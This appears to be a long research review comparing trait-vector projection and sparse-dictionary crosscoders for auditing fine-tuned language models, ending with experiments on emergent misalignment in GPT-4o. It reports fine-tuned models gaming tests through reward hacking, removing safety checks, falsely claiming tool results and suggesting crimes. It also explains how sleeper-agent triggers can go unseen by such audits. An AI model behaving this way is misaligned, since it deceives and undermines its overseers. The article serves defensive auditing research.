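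A shared latent can also reveal a change if its two decoder vectors have similar norms but point in different directions, which suggests that the models represent the same thing differently. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that such latents often fired on a single token in a specific context. An auditor who sorts latents only by relative decoder norm would miss them.

### Latents that only looked new

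Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with the L1 penalty on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat version, and found 3,176 latents that looked specific to the chat model. (They computed relative norm slightly differently. Their cut-off of 0.9 means that a latent's chat decoder is at least five times as long as its decoder for the original model, which makes r_j at least 0.83.) Most of these latents described things that the original model also represented, and they traced the errors to two effects of the penalty.

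Complete shrinkage can make a latent look new when fine-tuning only made it stronger. Suppose a latent fires with strength 1 and its direction is also present in the original model, but only with length 0.1. If λ is 0.3, keeping that length in the decoder adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to the loss. Dropping it adds only 0.1² = 0.01 in squared error. Training therefore sets the original model's decoder vector for that latent to zero.

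The other effect is latent decoupling. If both models represent politeness in the same way, the crosscoder could use one shared latent or two that fire together, one rebuilding politeness in the original model and the other in the fine-tuned model. The L1 penalty is the same in both cases because it adds up the same decoder lengths. If training produces the pair, the auditor sees one concept disappear and another appear, even though nothing has changed. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs with nearly identical directions. About 60 per cent fired mainly in different contexts, so some pairs reflect a real change in when the model uses a concept, though not a new concept.

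To detect both errors, they developed a test called latent scaling. It asks how much of a supposedly new latent is already present in the original model's activations. For each model, it finds the multiplier β that brings the latent's contribution closest to the activations y:

β_j = argmin over β of Σ_x ‖β f_j(x)d′_j − y(x)‖²

When d′_j has length 1, the solution is

β_j = Σ_x f_j(x)(d′_j · y(x)) / Σ_x f_j(x)²

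The test score ν_j is the original model's β divided by the fine-tuned model's β. Suppose a latent fires with strengths 1 and 2 on two texts. If the fine-tuned model's activations have dot products of 1 and 2 with the latent's direction, its β is (1 × 1 + 2 × 2)/(1² + 2²) = 1. If the original model's activations have dot products of 0 and 2, its β is (1 × 0 + 2 × 2)/5 = 0.8. The score is 0.8/1 = 0.8, so most of this supposedly new latent was present before fine-tuning. A score near 0 would support the claim that the latent is new.

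The same calculation can show which error occurred. The missing contribution is in the original model's reconstruction error after shrinkage, but in the reconstruction itself after decoupling, because other latents have supplied it. The researchers therefore ran the test separately on the reconstruction and the reconstruction error.

BatchTopK removes the causes of both errors. It puts no penalty on decoder length, so training has little reason to erase a weak contribution. It also counts a decoupled pair as two firings and a shared latent as one, which makes the shared latent cheaper. Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders of both kinds on five pairs of models and counted as false any apparently new latent with a score above 0.6:

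| Fine-tuned model | L1: apparently new | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparently new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

On Gemma's chat version, the BatchTopK crosscoder seems to capture more real differences than the L1 crosscoder, as well as fewer false ones. With a much stricter threshold of 0.2, 301 BatchTopK latents passed as specific to the chat model, compared with 13 L1 latents. But only 134 BatchTopK latents met the cut-off for relative decoder norm, so an auditor who examined only those would miss at least 167 of the 301.

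The researchers also ran a check that doesn't rely on latent scaling. They added the contributions of selected latents to the original model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the next-token predictions with the chat model's own. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms and split them into a higher-norm half and a lower-norm half. Near the start of a reply, adding the higher-norm half closed 50 per cent of the gap between the models' predictions, while adding the lower-norm half closed 6 per cent. For the L1 crosscoder, the higher-norm half did no better than the other. Relative decoder norm is thus a reasonable guide to what changed between the models when the crosscoder uses BatchTopK, but a poor one when it uses the L1 penalty.

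### The bias towards shared latents

BatchTopK found no new latents at the cut-off for the medical and reasoning models. Fine-tuning may have made few qualitative changes to those models, but crosscoders also have a bias that can hide real changes. They favor shared latents because these reduce the error for both models instead of one. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, takes priority over a latent that reduces only the fine-tuned model's error, by 1.0.

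This matters because, in practice, the dictionary is too small to represent every feature. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. When the dictionary was much larger than the number of true features, latents specific to one model fired about as often as shared ones. When its size was closer to that number, they fired more often than shared ones. In real models, they fired about ten times as often, and many responded to unrelated things. Because dictionary space is limited, a model-specific latent has to be useful on many texts to be included, so training tends to merge several differences into one latent that is hard to interpret.

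Minder and colleagues tested a possible remedy, choosing the strongest latents separately for each model. This produced more latents that looked specific to the chat model, but it also increased decoupling, and the number of genuinely chat-specific latents didn't rise.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared. Each shared latent has the same decoder direction for both models and only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty, so it can fire often. These latents capture much of what the models have in common, which leaves the others freer to describe differences. When the researchers compared a sleeper agent with an ordinary assistant this way, about 90 per cent of the latents specific to one model related to the expected behaviour.

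Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary before training into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. The decoder for model B cannot use A's latents, so training cannot adjust them to reduce B's error. In artificial data with 102 concepts that were each specific to one model, this design recovered more of those concepts than earlier crosscoders did, but it generally produced more false positives.

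Its partition fixes the relative decoder norm of every latent reserved for model A at exactly 0 or 1, so the norm can't be used as evidence that a latent is exclusive to one model. The researchers instead trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's direction. They then steered each model with its own version of that direction, and a language model judged how similar the effects were. They counted latents whose effects didn't carry over as exclusive.

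Jiralerspong and Bricken designed this crosscoder for models with different architectures. In early trials on base models and their fine-tunes, they found "mirror features", where each model gets its own latents for much the same contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also reported this problem. Auditing a fine-tuned model by comparing it with its base may therefore be one of the harder cases for this crosscoder.

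### The Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem and colleagues built the Delta-Crosscoder for narrow fine-tunes, where the change is small and appears on few texts. An ordinary crosscoder can rebuild both models' activations fairly well and miss such a change entirely. Theirs adds a delta loss, which measures how well the dictionary predicts the difference between the models:

L_Δ = ‖δ(x) − Σ_j f_j(x)(d′_j − d_j)‖²

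Here δ(x) is h′(x) − h(x), and the sum includes only latents outside the shared part of the dictionary. The researchers call this restriction masking. Without masking, a shared latent with slightly different decoders could account for the change, and the auditor would have no reason to examine it. The researchers add the delta loss to the usual reconstruction loss with a weight of 0.005, because larger values made the crosscoder reconstruct the activations less well.

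Shared latents make up 20 per cent of the dictionary, and the other 80 per cent are meant to capture differences. Each group has its own limit on how many latents can fire, so shared latents don't use up the limit for difference latents. That limit is also the lower of the two, which discourages training from spreading one change over many latents.

To produce training text for the crosscoder, the researchers had the original model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran every prompt with its answer through both models. These contrastive text pairs supplied about a tenth of the training tokens. If the customer-service model has started to promise refunds, and the prompts elicit those promises, the crosscoder's training text will include them without anyone having searched for refunds. But a model that promises refunds only to angry customers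 might never do so in answer to calm, general questions.

Kassem and colleagues report finding a relevant latent in all ten model organisms they tested. A dictionary with five latents per dimension usually showed one or two dominant latents for a behaviour, while one with 32 per dimension split the harmful behaviour into about six related latents.

### From a latent to a finding

All these methods give the auditor a ranked list of numbered latents. To find out what latent 8,412 represents, the auditor collects the texts on which it fires most strongly. If they all show a customer being promised money back, "refund promises" is a reasonable first guess.

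A latent's strongest examples can be misleading, because it may also fire weakly on many other things. Minder and colleagues therefore divided each latent's firings into strong, medium and weak thirds, and gave a language model ten examples from each to write a label. They scored the label on new examples mixed with texts on similar subjects where the latent did not fire. A good label makes it possible to tell which texts made the latent fire. For example, if a latent fired only on promises of refunds and the other texts included ordinary questions about refund policy, the label "refunds" would fail, but "promises an unauthorised refund" might pass.

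A label that predicts where a latent fires doesn't show that the latent affects behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that steering with some latents had no consistent effect, even though those latents had clear subjects. The auditor therefore steers the fine-tuned model by adding the latent's decoder direction and then subtracting it. Kassem and colleagues did this at ten strengths, five positive and five negative, with open prompts such as "What's on your mind?" If adding the refund direction leads the customer-service model to offer refunds unprompted, and subtracting it stops the model from promising them, the auditor has good evidence that the latent helps control the behaviour.

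Steering the original model with the same direction tests whether it had the capacity before fine-tuning. If the original also starts promising refunds, it probably did, and fine-tuning made that capacity more active. A crosscoder cannot make this distinction on its own. Minder and colleagues note that a latent specific to the fine-tuned model may be a new concept or an old one that now fires in different places.

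### Where judgement comes back in

Researchers call dictionary diffing unsupervised, which is largely true of the training, since nobody specifies which changes the dictionary should represent. But a person has to choose the texts, the layer and the number of latents to inspect. Kassem and colleagues examined the top three latents for each model, which suits a model organism with one deliberate change better than a commercial fine-tune with dozens.

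Expectations play a more direct role in choosing which latents to examine. When Bricken and colleagues asked Claude to flag suspicious latents, they had to name the suspicious topics in the prompt. For the insecure-code model, they replaced "deception" and "deployment mode" with topics such as password theft. Even then, Claude missed the latent that had rotated most in the full-sized version of that model. That latent fired on an innocuous sentence asking for code, and the short excerpts Claude read usually left out the trigger that came before the sentence.

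Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most of the latents their method marks as exclusive reflect no meaningful difference in behaviour. They selected latents with potentially concerning labels and tested those by steering. They had expected some of their main findings from earlier work, but at least one, a latent controlling refusals over copyright, surprised them. They recommend using crosscoders to screen for possible differences and other tests to confirm them.

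This gives dictionary diffing an advantage over projection for unlisted traits. The auditor only has to recognise unauthorised refunds in a set of examples, not think of them beforehand. The advantage is much weaker for unnamed changes. A dictionary may well contain a latent for such a change, but if neither a person nor a language model can describe what the latent's examples have in common, the usual procedure is to label it uninterpretable and drop it from the list.

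## What each method can miss, and what it costs

An auditor who drops an uninterpretable latent misses a change that the dictionary represented. The audit also misses many changes because the dictionary never represents them. The definitions of the two methods are enough to work out what kinds of change each can miss, how many false alarms to expect and roughly how much work an audit takes.

### Movement outside the trait list

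Projection measures only the part of a shift that lies in the span of the trait vectors, which is the part that adding multiples of those vectors could produce. Suppose activations have three dimensions, and the auditor of the customer-service model has a sycophancy vector (1, 0, 0) and a politeness vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). Fine-tuning has shifted the activations by (0.3, 0, 1.2). The projections are 0.30 for sycophancy and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for politeness, so the auditor might report that the model has become slightly more sycophantic and polite. But neither projection includes the largest part of the shift, which is in the third dimension, where both trait vectors are zero.

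To find how much of the shift the two vectors cover, the auditor first removes the sycophancy part from the politeness vector and rescales what is left to length 1, which gives (0, 1, 0). Without this step, adding the squares of the projections would count some of the movement twice, because the vectors overlap. The projections are now 0.3 and 0, so the vectors cover 0.3² = 0.09 out of a squared length of 0.3² + 1.2² = 1.53. That is about 6 per cent of the shift, so they miss about 94 per cent.

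In a real model, trait vectors could capture a far smaller share of the shift. A shift in a random direction spreads its squared length evenly, on average, over all the dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, seven independent trait vectors would capture 7/4,096 of the squared length, or 0.17 per cent. The 53 traits that Zeng and colleagues used would capture 1.3 per cent, and capturing half would take 2,048.

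Different fine-tunes tend to shift a model in related ways, though, because they adjust a network that already has a structure. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each of four models three times on each of four datasets, which gave 12 shifts per model. A single axis accounted for 37 to 78 per cent of the variation among a model's shifts, and five axes accounted for about 97 per cent or more. When the researchers kept the lengths of the shifts but randomised their directions, one axis rarely accounted for more than 13 to 24 per cent, depending on the model. The five-axis figure is weaker evidence, because repeated runs on the same dataset probably moved the model in much the same direction, leaving little more than four distinct directions among the 12 shifts.

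The same study reports that one axis explains 78.6 per cent of the variation across all four models, but this figure describes the shifts after projection onto seven traits. Projection removes everything outside the span of those traits, so the figure doesn't show how much of the original shifts the traits captured.

Real shifts may share a component that has little to do with any particular trait. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B-Base, each trained towards a different trait, by averaging each model's shift over 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had a positive cosine, even where the behaviours were opposites, largely because about half the length of each shift lay along one shared axis of "fine-tuned" drift. The starting model was a base model, so the axis may partly represent learning to answer as an assistant.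 A trait list could therefore leave out much of a shift and still cover everything that worries the auditor.

Which directions the list contains seems to matter more than how much of the shift they cover. Nghiem and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict how often a checkpoint would give misaligned answers from its shift along seven traits. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if that rate was above 6 per cent. With traits related to alignment, such as honesty and corrigibility (accepting correction), the model missed 1.8 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints, and with honesty alone it missed 2.8 per cent. With seven unrelated traits, such as verbosity and warmth, it missed 36.9 per cent, and with seven random directions it missed 43.9 per cent.

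A list of traits that does well in calibration can still fail on new data. Harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness had the best worst-case performance of any three traits on the fine-tunes used for calibration, but on new datasets they missed every dangerous checkpoint of the Llama model. Using harmlessness, honesty and corrigibility instead gave the same results as using all seven traits.

### The remainder as a warning sign

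An auditor can at least measure what the list leaves out by subtracting the part of the shift that lies within the span of the trait vectors. In the example, the remainder is (0, 0, 1.2). An unusually long remainder would suggest a change that the traits don't describe. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues report the length of the full shift separately from its projections.

The length of the remainder is hard to interpret by itself, because most of an ordinary shift may lie outside the span of a short list of trait vectors. The auditor has to compare it with the remainders from harmless fine-tunes of the same model. When Nghiem and colleagues predicted danger from the length of the full shift alone, they missed 24 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2 per cent of safe ones. Length is therefore informative, at least when the reference fine-tunes resemble the one under audit.

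The length of training is an important part of that resemblance, since harmless drift also builds up as training continues. The researchers fine-tuned the same four models for 626 steps on ordinary instructions, and the models remained well behaved. An alarm based only on the distance moved along the main axis of drift still went off at about 69 per cent of the checkpoints. When the alarm also accounted for the number of training steps, it flagged no checkpoints for three of the models and 2.8 per cent for the fourth.

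Even a reliable warning of this kind doesn't show what changed. A new way of formatting replies and a habit of promising refunds could each leave a remainder of length 1.2. The remainder's direction contains more information than its length, but it is at right angles to every vector on the list, so none of the auditor's labels apply to it. The auditor could compare it with the directions in a sparse dictionary, if the dictionary has learned the relevant one.

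### Changes too rare or too weak for a dictionary

A dictionary gives a change its own latent only if doing so reduces the reconstruction error enough. Suppose a latent has a direction of length 1 that doesn't overlap with the others. If it fires with strength s on a share p of the tokens, leaving it out adds p × s² to the mean squared error. As an illustration, say that refund promises fire on 0.1 per cent of tokens with strength 5, while some common feature of ordinary text fires on 20 per cent with strength 1:

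- Refund promises: 0.001 × 5² = 0.025
- Common feature: 0.2 × 1² = 0.2

Learning the common feature reduces the dictionary's reconstruction error eight times as much as learning the rare one. In a crosscoder, it may reduce the error 16 times as much if both models share the common feature. Kassem and colleagues designed the Delta-Crosscoder to counteract this bias toward shared features.

A dictionary can miss rare changes because it has a limited number of latents, and weak changes because it limits how often latents fire. The refund latent removes 25 units of squared error each time it fires and the common one removes 1, so a cap on firings such as BatchTopK favours refunds, but refunds may not get a latent at all. Now suppose fine-tuning also makes the model very slightly more flattering, which adds 0.2 along some direction on half of all tokens. Leaving this out adds 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02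 to the error, nearly as much as leaving out refunds. But a latent for flattery would remove only 0.04 each time it fired, so the cap would usually exclude it in favour of stronger latents.

With projection, the same two changes produce average shifts (frequency times size) along the matching vectors of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for flattery and 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 for refunds. An auditor with both vectors would find the flattery much more easily if the readings were equally noisy. Squaring gives rare but strong changes more weight than averaging does.

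A dictionary also sees few examples of very rare changes during training. Something that happens once in 10 million tokens appears about 20 times in 200 million tokens of training text. Kassem and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired in the last 10 million training tokens, so a latent for such a change could easily be counted as dead. By this definition, between 8 and 64 per cent of the latents were dead in the Delta-Crosscoders they list. If most of those latents really represented nothing, the dictionaries were effectively much smaller than their nominal size.

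The dictionary may also fail to learn concepts that aren't especially rare. The same Delta-Crosscoders reproduced 72 to 80 per cent of the variance in activations, and the rest may include noise and concepts without a latent. Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on part of GPT-4o's pre-training data because they expected the important concepts to form at that stage, so the SAE might have no latent for a concept acquired later. The auditor can check whether the reconstruction error has shifted between the two models, but the error, like the remainder from a trait list, has no labels.

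Finally, a dictionary can split a concept across several latents. A single latent for refund promises might rise in mean strength by 1.2 and top the auditor's list, but if a larger dictionary has six latents for refunds on flights, hotels, subscriptions and so on, each might rise by only 0.2 and rank below dozens of unrelated latents. Rank is also an imperfect guide to a latent's influence on behavior. The ten latents that Wang and colleagues found to control misalignment most strongly ranked between 10th and 573rd by how much they had risen.

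### What neither method can detect

Both methods depend on the texts that the auditor runs through the models. If δ(x) is zero for all of those texts, then every projection is zero, and so is every difference between the latents of a fixed SAE. For a sleeper agent, δ(x) can be close to zero when the trigger is absent.

An audit can miss a backdoor if none of its texts contain the trigger. If a trigger appears in one ordinary text in 10,000, a set of 115 prompts, the number Nghiem and colleagues used at each checkpoint, has a 99 per cent chance of not containing it. A set of 10,000 still has a 37 per cent chance. If the trigger is a random string chosen to be hard to guess, adding more ordinary text would make practically no difference. Training on a trigger may also leave traces that appear when the model processes other texts, as narrow fine-tuning often does, but an auditor can't rely on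 that. The stage-wise experiments on sleeper agents used text containing the trigger to help find the relevant latents. Nghiem and colleagues say that their results don't cover deliberately hidden backdoors.

Auditing the wrong layer can also hide a change. For a given text, a layer's activations depend only on the weights up to that layer, so if fine-tuning changed only later layers, the measured shift would be zero. Most fine-tunes change layers throughout the model, so a complete miss is unlikely, but the measurement can still be poor. Nghiem and colleagues tried four layers per model. Their monitor worked about equally well at all four for Llama and Gemma, but noticeably worse at some for Mistral and Qwen.

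Comparing two models also can't reveal a fault they share. If the original customer-service model already promised refunds, and fine-tuning left this unchanged, the comparison would show no shift. In one test, Nghiem and colleagues began fine-tuning from models that were already misaligned. Their monitor, calibrated on models that started out well behaved, never raised an alarm. Recalibrating it produced alarms, but no setting gave both few misses and few false alarms. An auditor who doesn't trust the original model has to test its behaviour directly or compare it with a different model.

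### False alarms

An auditor who checks thousands of latents will find some that appear to have changed purely by chance. Suppose the auditor flags every reading that rises by more than three standard errors. (The standard error is the typical amount by which an average varies from one sample of texts to another.) If nothing has really changed and the averages follow a normal distribution, each reading has a 0.135 per cent chance of crossing that threshold. Multiplying by the number of readings gives the expected number of false alarms:

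| Readings | False alarms at three standard errors | Threshold for a 5 per cent chance of any |
|---|---|---|
| 7 traits | 0.01 | 2.45 standard errors |
| 20,000 latents | 27 | 4.56 standard errors |
| 2.1 million latents | 2,800 | 5.46 standard errors |

The last column uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of readings. Going from 7 readings to 2.1 million slightly more than doubles the threshold. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of texts, so a given change can still cross the higher threshold if the auditor uses about five times as many texts. By this calculation, false alarms due to chance are manageable even with a very large dictionary.

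A looser correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged latents that are false alarms. If the auditor sets it at 10 per cent and flags 100 latents, about 10 may be false alarms. This suits an audit in which somebody will follow up every flag.

The auditor can also choose latents using one set of texts and retest them on another. Only about four of the 2,800 false alarms would exceed three standard errors again. Retesting on new texts is particularly useful for latents that fire on very few texts, because the normal distribution is a poor approximation for them and one unusual text can change the average a lot.

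Testing on fresh text doesn't remove errors that come from the dictionary itself, such as latents that look new only because of the L1 penalty. Minder and colleagues ran their latent-scaling test for such errors on 50 million tokens, enough to make chance unimportant, but the tokens came from the crosscoder's training set. Running the test on new text would show whether the result depended on that training data.

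A bigger difficulty is that fine-tuning probably shifts a model a little along almost every direction, and with enough texts even tiny shifts become statistically significant. The auditor therefore needs to know whether a reading has moved further than it would in a harmless fine-tune. Kassem and colleagues ran the Delta-Crosscoder on two identical models and found no standout latents, but this is an easier test than an ordinary fine-tune because identical models have no drift.

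Nghiem and colleagues ran a harder test of projection. They fine-tuned each of their four models on 1,000 replies that endorsed recklessness in extreme sports, and separately on safety-conscious replies to the same prompts. In the Llama and Qwen models, the safety-conscious training shifted the seven trait readings 72 and 65 per cent as far as the reckless training did. The size of the shift alone could easily have misled an auditor. The monitor also used the pattern across the traits, and it flagged 2 of 216 safe checkpoints and missed 6 of 96 dangerous ones.

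### The cost of obtaining the directions

Trait vectors take very little compute when the list of traits is short. For each trait, Nghiem and colleagues combined ten instructions, five for the trait and five against it, with 30 questions. This made 300 prompts per trait, or 2,100 for all seven. They recorded the activations just before the model would have started to answer, so they didn't need to generate or grade any answers.

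The usual recipe takes more work because it needs graded answers. To build an "evil" vector for comparison, Nghiem and colleagues generated 1,000 pairs of answers per model. At that rate, 53 traits would require 106,000 graded answers per model. Someone also has to prepare the prompts, and the inventory Zeng and colleagues used has 40 per trait, or 2,120 altogether.

Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on about 200 million tokens, including answers to 200,000 prompts. If the 2,100 trait prompts averaged 60 tokens each, they would total 126,000 tokens, about 1/1,600 as many. Both models also have to process every token used to train the crosscoder. Storing both models' activations, with 4,096 dimensions and two bytes per number, would take about 3.3 terabytes. The auditor can avoid most of this storage by computing activations as training needs them and then discarding them.

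A small enough SAE takes almost no compute to train. Nghiem and colleagues trained SAEs with 256 latents in a few seconds each on a single GPU. But these SAEs had far fewer latents than the models had dimensions, whereas the Delta-Crosscoders had at least five latents per dimension. The SAE monitors missed 32 to 42 per cent of dangerous checkpoints, but because the SAEs were so small, this is little evidence of how a full-sized dictionary would perform. Nghiem and colleagues also averaged the activations over all the prompts before encoding them, so a latent could not pick up a change confined to a few prompts.

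The table compares the seven-trait list, Wang and colleagues' SAE, and a Delta-Crosscoder in the larger size that Kassem and colleagues normally used. The storage estimates assume 4,096 dimensions and two bytes per number, which may not match GPT-4o.

| | Seven trait vectors | SAE for GPT-4o | Delta-Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2,100 prompts with chosen traits | Part of the pre-training data | About 200 million tokens |
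| Directions | 7 | 2.1 million latents | 20,480 latents |
| Storage for the directions | 57 kilobytes | 34 gigabytes | 0.7 gigabytes |
| For another fine-tune | Reuse | Reuse | Train again |
| Candidates examined | 7 readings | 1,000 latents | 3 latents |

### Reuse and inspection

The work of training a dictionary matters less if the auditor can reuse it. Wang and colleagues applied one SAE to a series of GPT-4o fine-tunes, but a crosscoder is trained for a single pair of models. A company with 50 fine-tunes of the same original would need to train 50 Delta-Crosscoders on about 10 billion tokens in total, although it could reuse the original model's answers.

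Trait vectors are also reusable, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues' results suggest that they usually still work after a brief fine-tune. Turning their readings into an alarm takes more work than extracting the vectors. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their alarm on 48 fine-tuning runs with 13 checkpoints each. They tested every checkpoint on 72 questions and asked a judge to grade each answer twice, for a total of about 90,000 gradings. Afterwards, each new checkpoint needed only 115 prompts and seven projections, with no generated answers.

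The alarm's calibration doesn't always carry over to new models, training methods or prompts. When calibrated on the four smaller models, the alarm missed every dangerous checkpoint of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, though it missed none for Phi-4, another model of that size. Recalibrating on Qwen's own fine-tunes reduced the misses to 16 per cent. The alarm had also been calibrated on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. It missed about 22 per cent of dangerous checkpoints when all the weights were trained instead. Even rewording the prompts used to extract the vectors raised the misses from 1.8 to 8.8 per cent at the same threshold.

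Inspecting latents can take more work than any other part of a dictionary audit. In the GPT-4o study, Wang and colleagues steered with 1,000 candidate latents to arrive at their final ten. Testing each latent on 44 prompts, with one answer per prompt, would produce 44,000 answers to grade. A language model can grade them if the auditor already knows which behaviour to look for, as Wang and colleagues did. Otherwise, somebody has to work out what each latent represents, which would take 83 hours for 1,000 latents at five minutes each.

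Inspecting three latents per model, as Kassem and colleagues did, takes much less work. Steering with each latent at ten strengths on nine open prompts produces 270 answers, few enough for one person to read in a day. But an auditor who inspected only three latents in the customer-service model might find its new tone and vocabulary and miss the refunds.

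## Experiments on emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a good first test of both methods because researchers can produce it on demand and already know what it looks like. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested dictionary diffing on it by comparing GPT-4o with fine-tuned versions of the same model.

### The search through GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write sets of 6,000 questions and answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each subject had a set of correct answers, a set of obviously incorrect ones and a set of subtly incorrect ones. They also made sets of secure and insecure code.

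Each fine-tuned model answered 44 questions designed to measure broad misalignment, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A grading model counted the answers that showed an intention to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Models trained on incorrect answers or insecure code became misaligned, and models trained on the correct versions did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ten quick ways to make money. Subtly incorrect answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously incorrect ones, and they are also harder to spot by reading the data.

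The SAE had 2.1 million latents, of which 64 fired on each token. The researchers trained it on 136 billion tokens of pre-training text, using activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They then searched for latents that control misalignment:

1. They ran the 44 questions through GPT-4o and nine misaligned fine-tunes, and computed each latent's average increase.
2. They kept the 1,000 latents that had increased most.
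3. They steered GPT-4o with each of these at the same strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
4. They tried the 40 at a range of strengths, chose the highest one that left at most 10 per cent of answers incoherent, and kept the ten latents with the strongest effect.

Subtracting these latents from the misaligned models also reduced their misalignment. Averaging over nine fine-tunes ranked the latents consistently, but a single misaligned model was enough to rank the most relevant ones at the top. This is encouraging for auditors, who usually have only one fine-tune to examine.

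The researchers labelled each latent based on the texts that activated it most strongly. Six of the ten related to sarcasm or something close to it, such as satirical bad advice and scathing reviews. Three related to fiction or first-person narrative. They called the remaining latent, which had the strongest effect, the "toxic persona" latent.

### The toxic persona latent

In pre-training text, this latent fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it fires on jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its rules), especially those that ask the model to play an unscrupulous character. If one such prompt is compared with an ordinary instruction, the latent's peak strength is higher on the jailbreak about 96 per cent of the time. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with the latent, the model answered like a comically evil villain.

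"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" suggests that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model becomes broadly misaligned. One experiment supports part of this account. Steering the original model with the toxic persona latent made it better at predicting every set of incorrect advice and worse at predicting almost every set of correct advice. Strengthening this latent is therefore a direct way for the model to fit bad training data.

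Across the synthetic advice and code datasets, the increase in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The researchers had chosen the latent using many of the same misaligned models, which makes this result less impressive. Models trained on human-written data are a harder test. After a few steps of training on such data, even when it was harmless, GPT-4o sometimes gave incoherent answers and bad advice. One model trained on ordinary Python functions told a user to keep a neighbour off the lawn by urinating on it every morning. The latent barely rose in models like this. Wang and colleagues think the cause was different from emergent misalignment, which seems likely, but an auditor who relied on this latent would have missed the problem.

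### The early warning

The researchers varied the share of incorrect answers in the training set to see how much bad data it takes to make a model misaligned. The misalignment score rose above zero at 25 per cent for subtly incorrect health advice, but only at 75 per cent for insecure code. The toxic persona latent had already risen substantially at 5 per cent, when the misalignment score was still zero.

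The latent may have detected misbehaviour that was already present but too rare for the test to catch. If a model gives no misaligned answers in 440 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.7 per cent. The latent may also have responded to the narrow behaviour the model was learning. When Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of behaviours at different shares of insecure code, the tendency to write vulnerable code rose before the others did. The latent would still be useful to an auditor in either case, but neither explanation implies that it predicted a change before the change began.

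A model trained to cheat gives better evidence that the latent can expose something a standard test misses. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that passed their tests dishonestly, for example by rewriting or skipping them. (Getting credit this way without doing the task is called reward hacking.) The model scored 0 per cent on the 44 questions, yet the toxic persona latent was more active than in a model trained on honest answers. Further tests showed that the cheating model had also become more likely to:

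- claim results from tools it could not use;
- remove safety checks that got in the way of its task;
- invent facts about events after its training data ended.

The latent thus pointed to a model with real problems, but it did not identify all of them. Steering with it made the model sabotage safety checks and invent facts more often, but did not increase its false claims about tools. The researchers could find latents for the specific problems only after they had tests that showed those problems, so they repeated the comparison with prompts from the three new tests. They found a latent for deception, which increased the false claims about tools, and one for descriptions of crimes, which had the largest effect on sabotage.

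It is too early to set an alarm threshold from these results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has stable internal signatures. In its experiments, differences in the length of the training answers were a large part of why a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once. An auditor would want to check that a rise in a latent's activation doesn't have a similarly superficial cause.

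### How much the dictionary discovered

The main search used questions already known to bring out the misbehaviour, both to rank the latents and to measure the effects of steering. The researchers therefore repeated the ranking without those questions, using 100 random examples from each model's own training data:

| Latent | Rank using the 44 questions | Rank using training data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
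| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | Below 1,000 |

The four highest-ranked latents in the original search all stayed in the top 100. At five minutes each, an auditor could read 100 latents in a little over eight hours, and a latent for toxic characters would stand out in a model meant to give medical advice. Dictionary diffing could therefore plausibly have revealed emergent misalignment to someone who had never heard of it.

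This ranking also averages over nine fine-tunes, which is one reason for caution. Averaging partly cancels out changes specific to medicine or law, but in a single fine-tune those changes could push the toxic persona latent further down the list. Wang and colleagues found that one model was enough when they used the 44 questions, but they do not report the same check for the training data.

The auditor would also have to work out which of the 100 latents affect behaviour. Wang and colleagues say they don't know how well this step would work without a known misbehaviour to measure. Steering on open questions, as Kassem and colleagues did with the Delta-Crosscoder, would probably expose the toxic persona latent, since its effects are blatant. The sarcasm in fiction latent is a harder case, because many auditors would see that label and not investigate it further.

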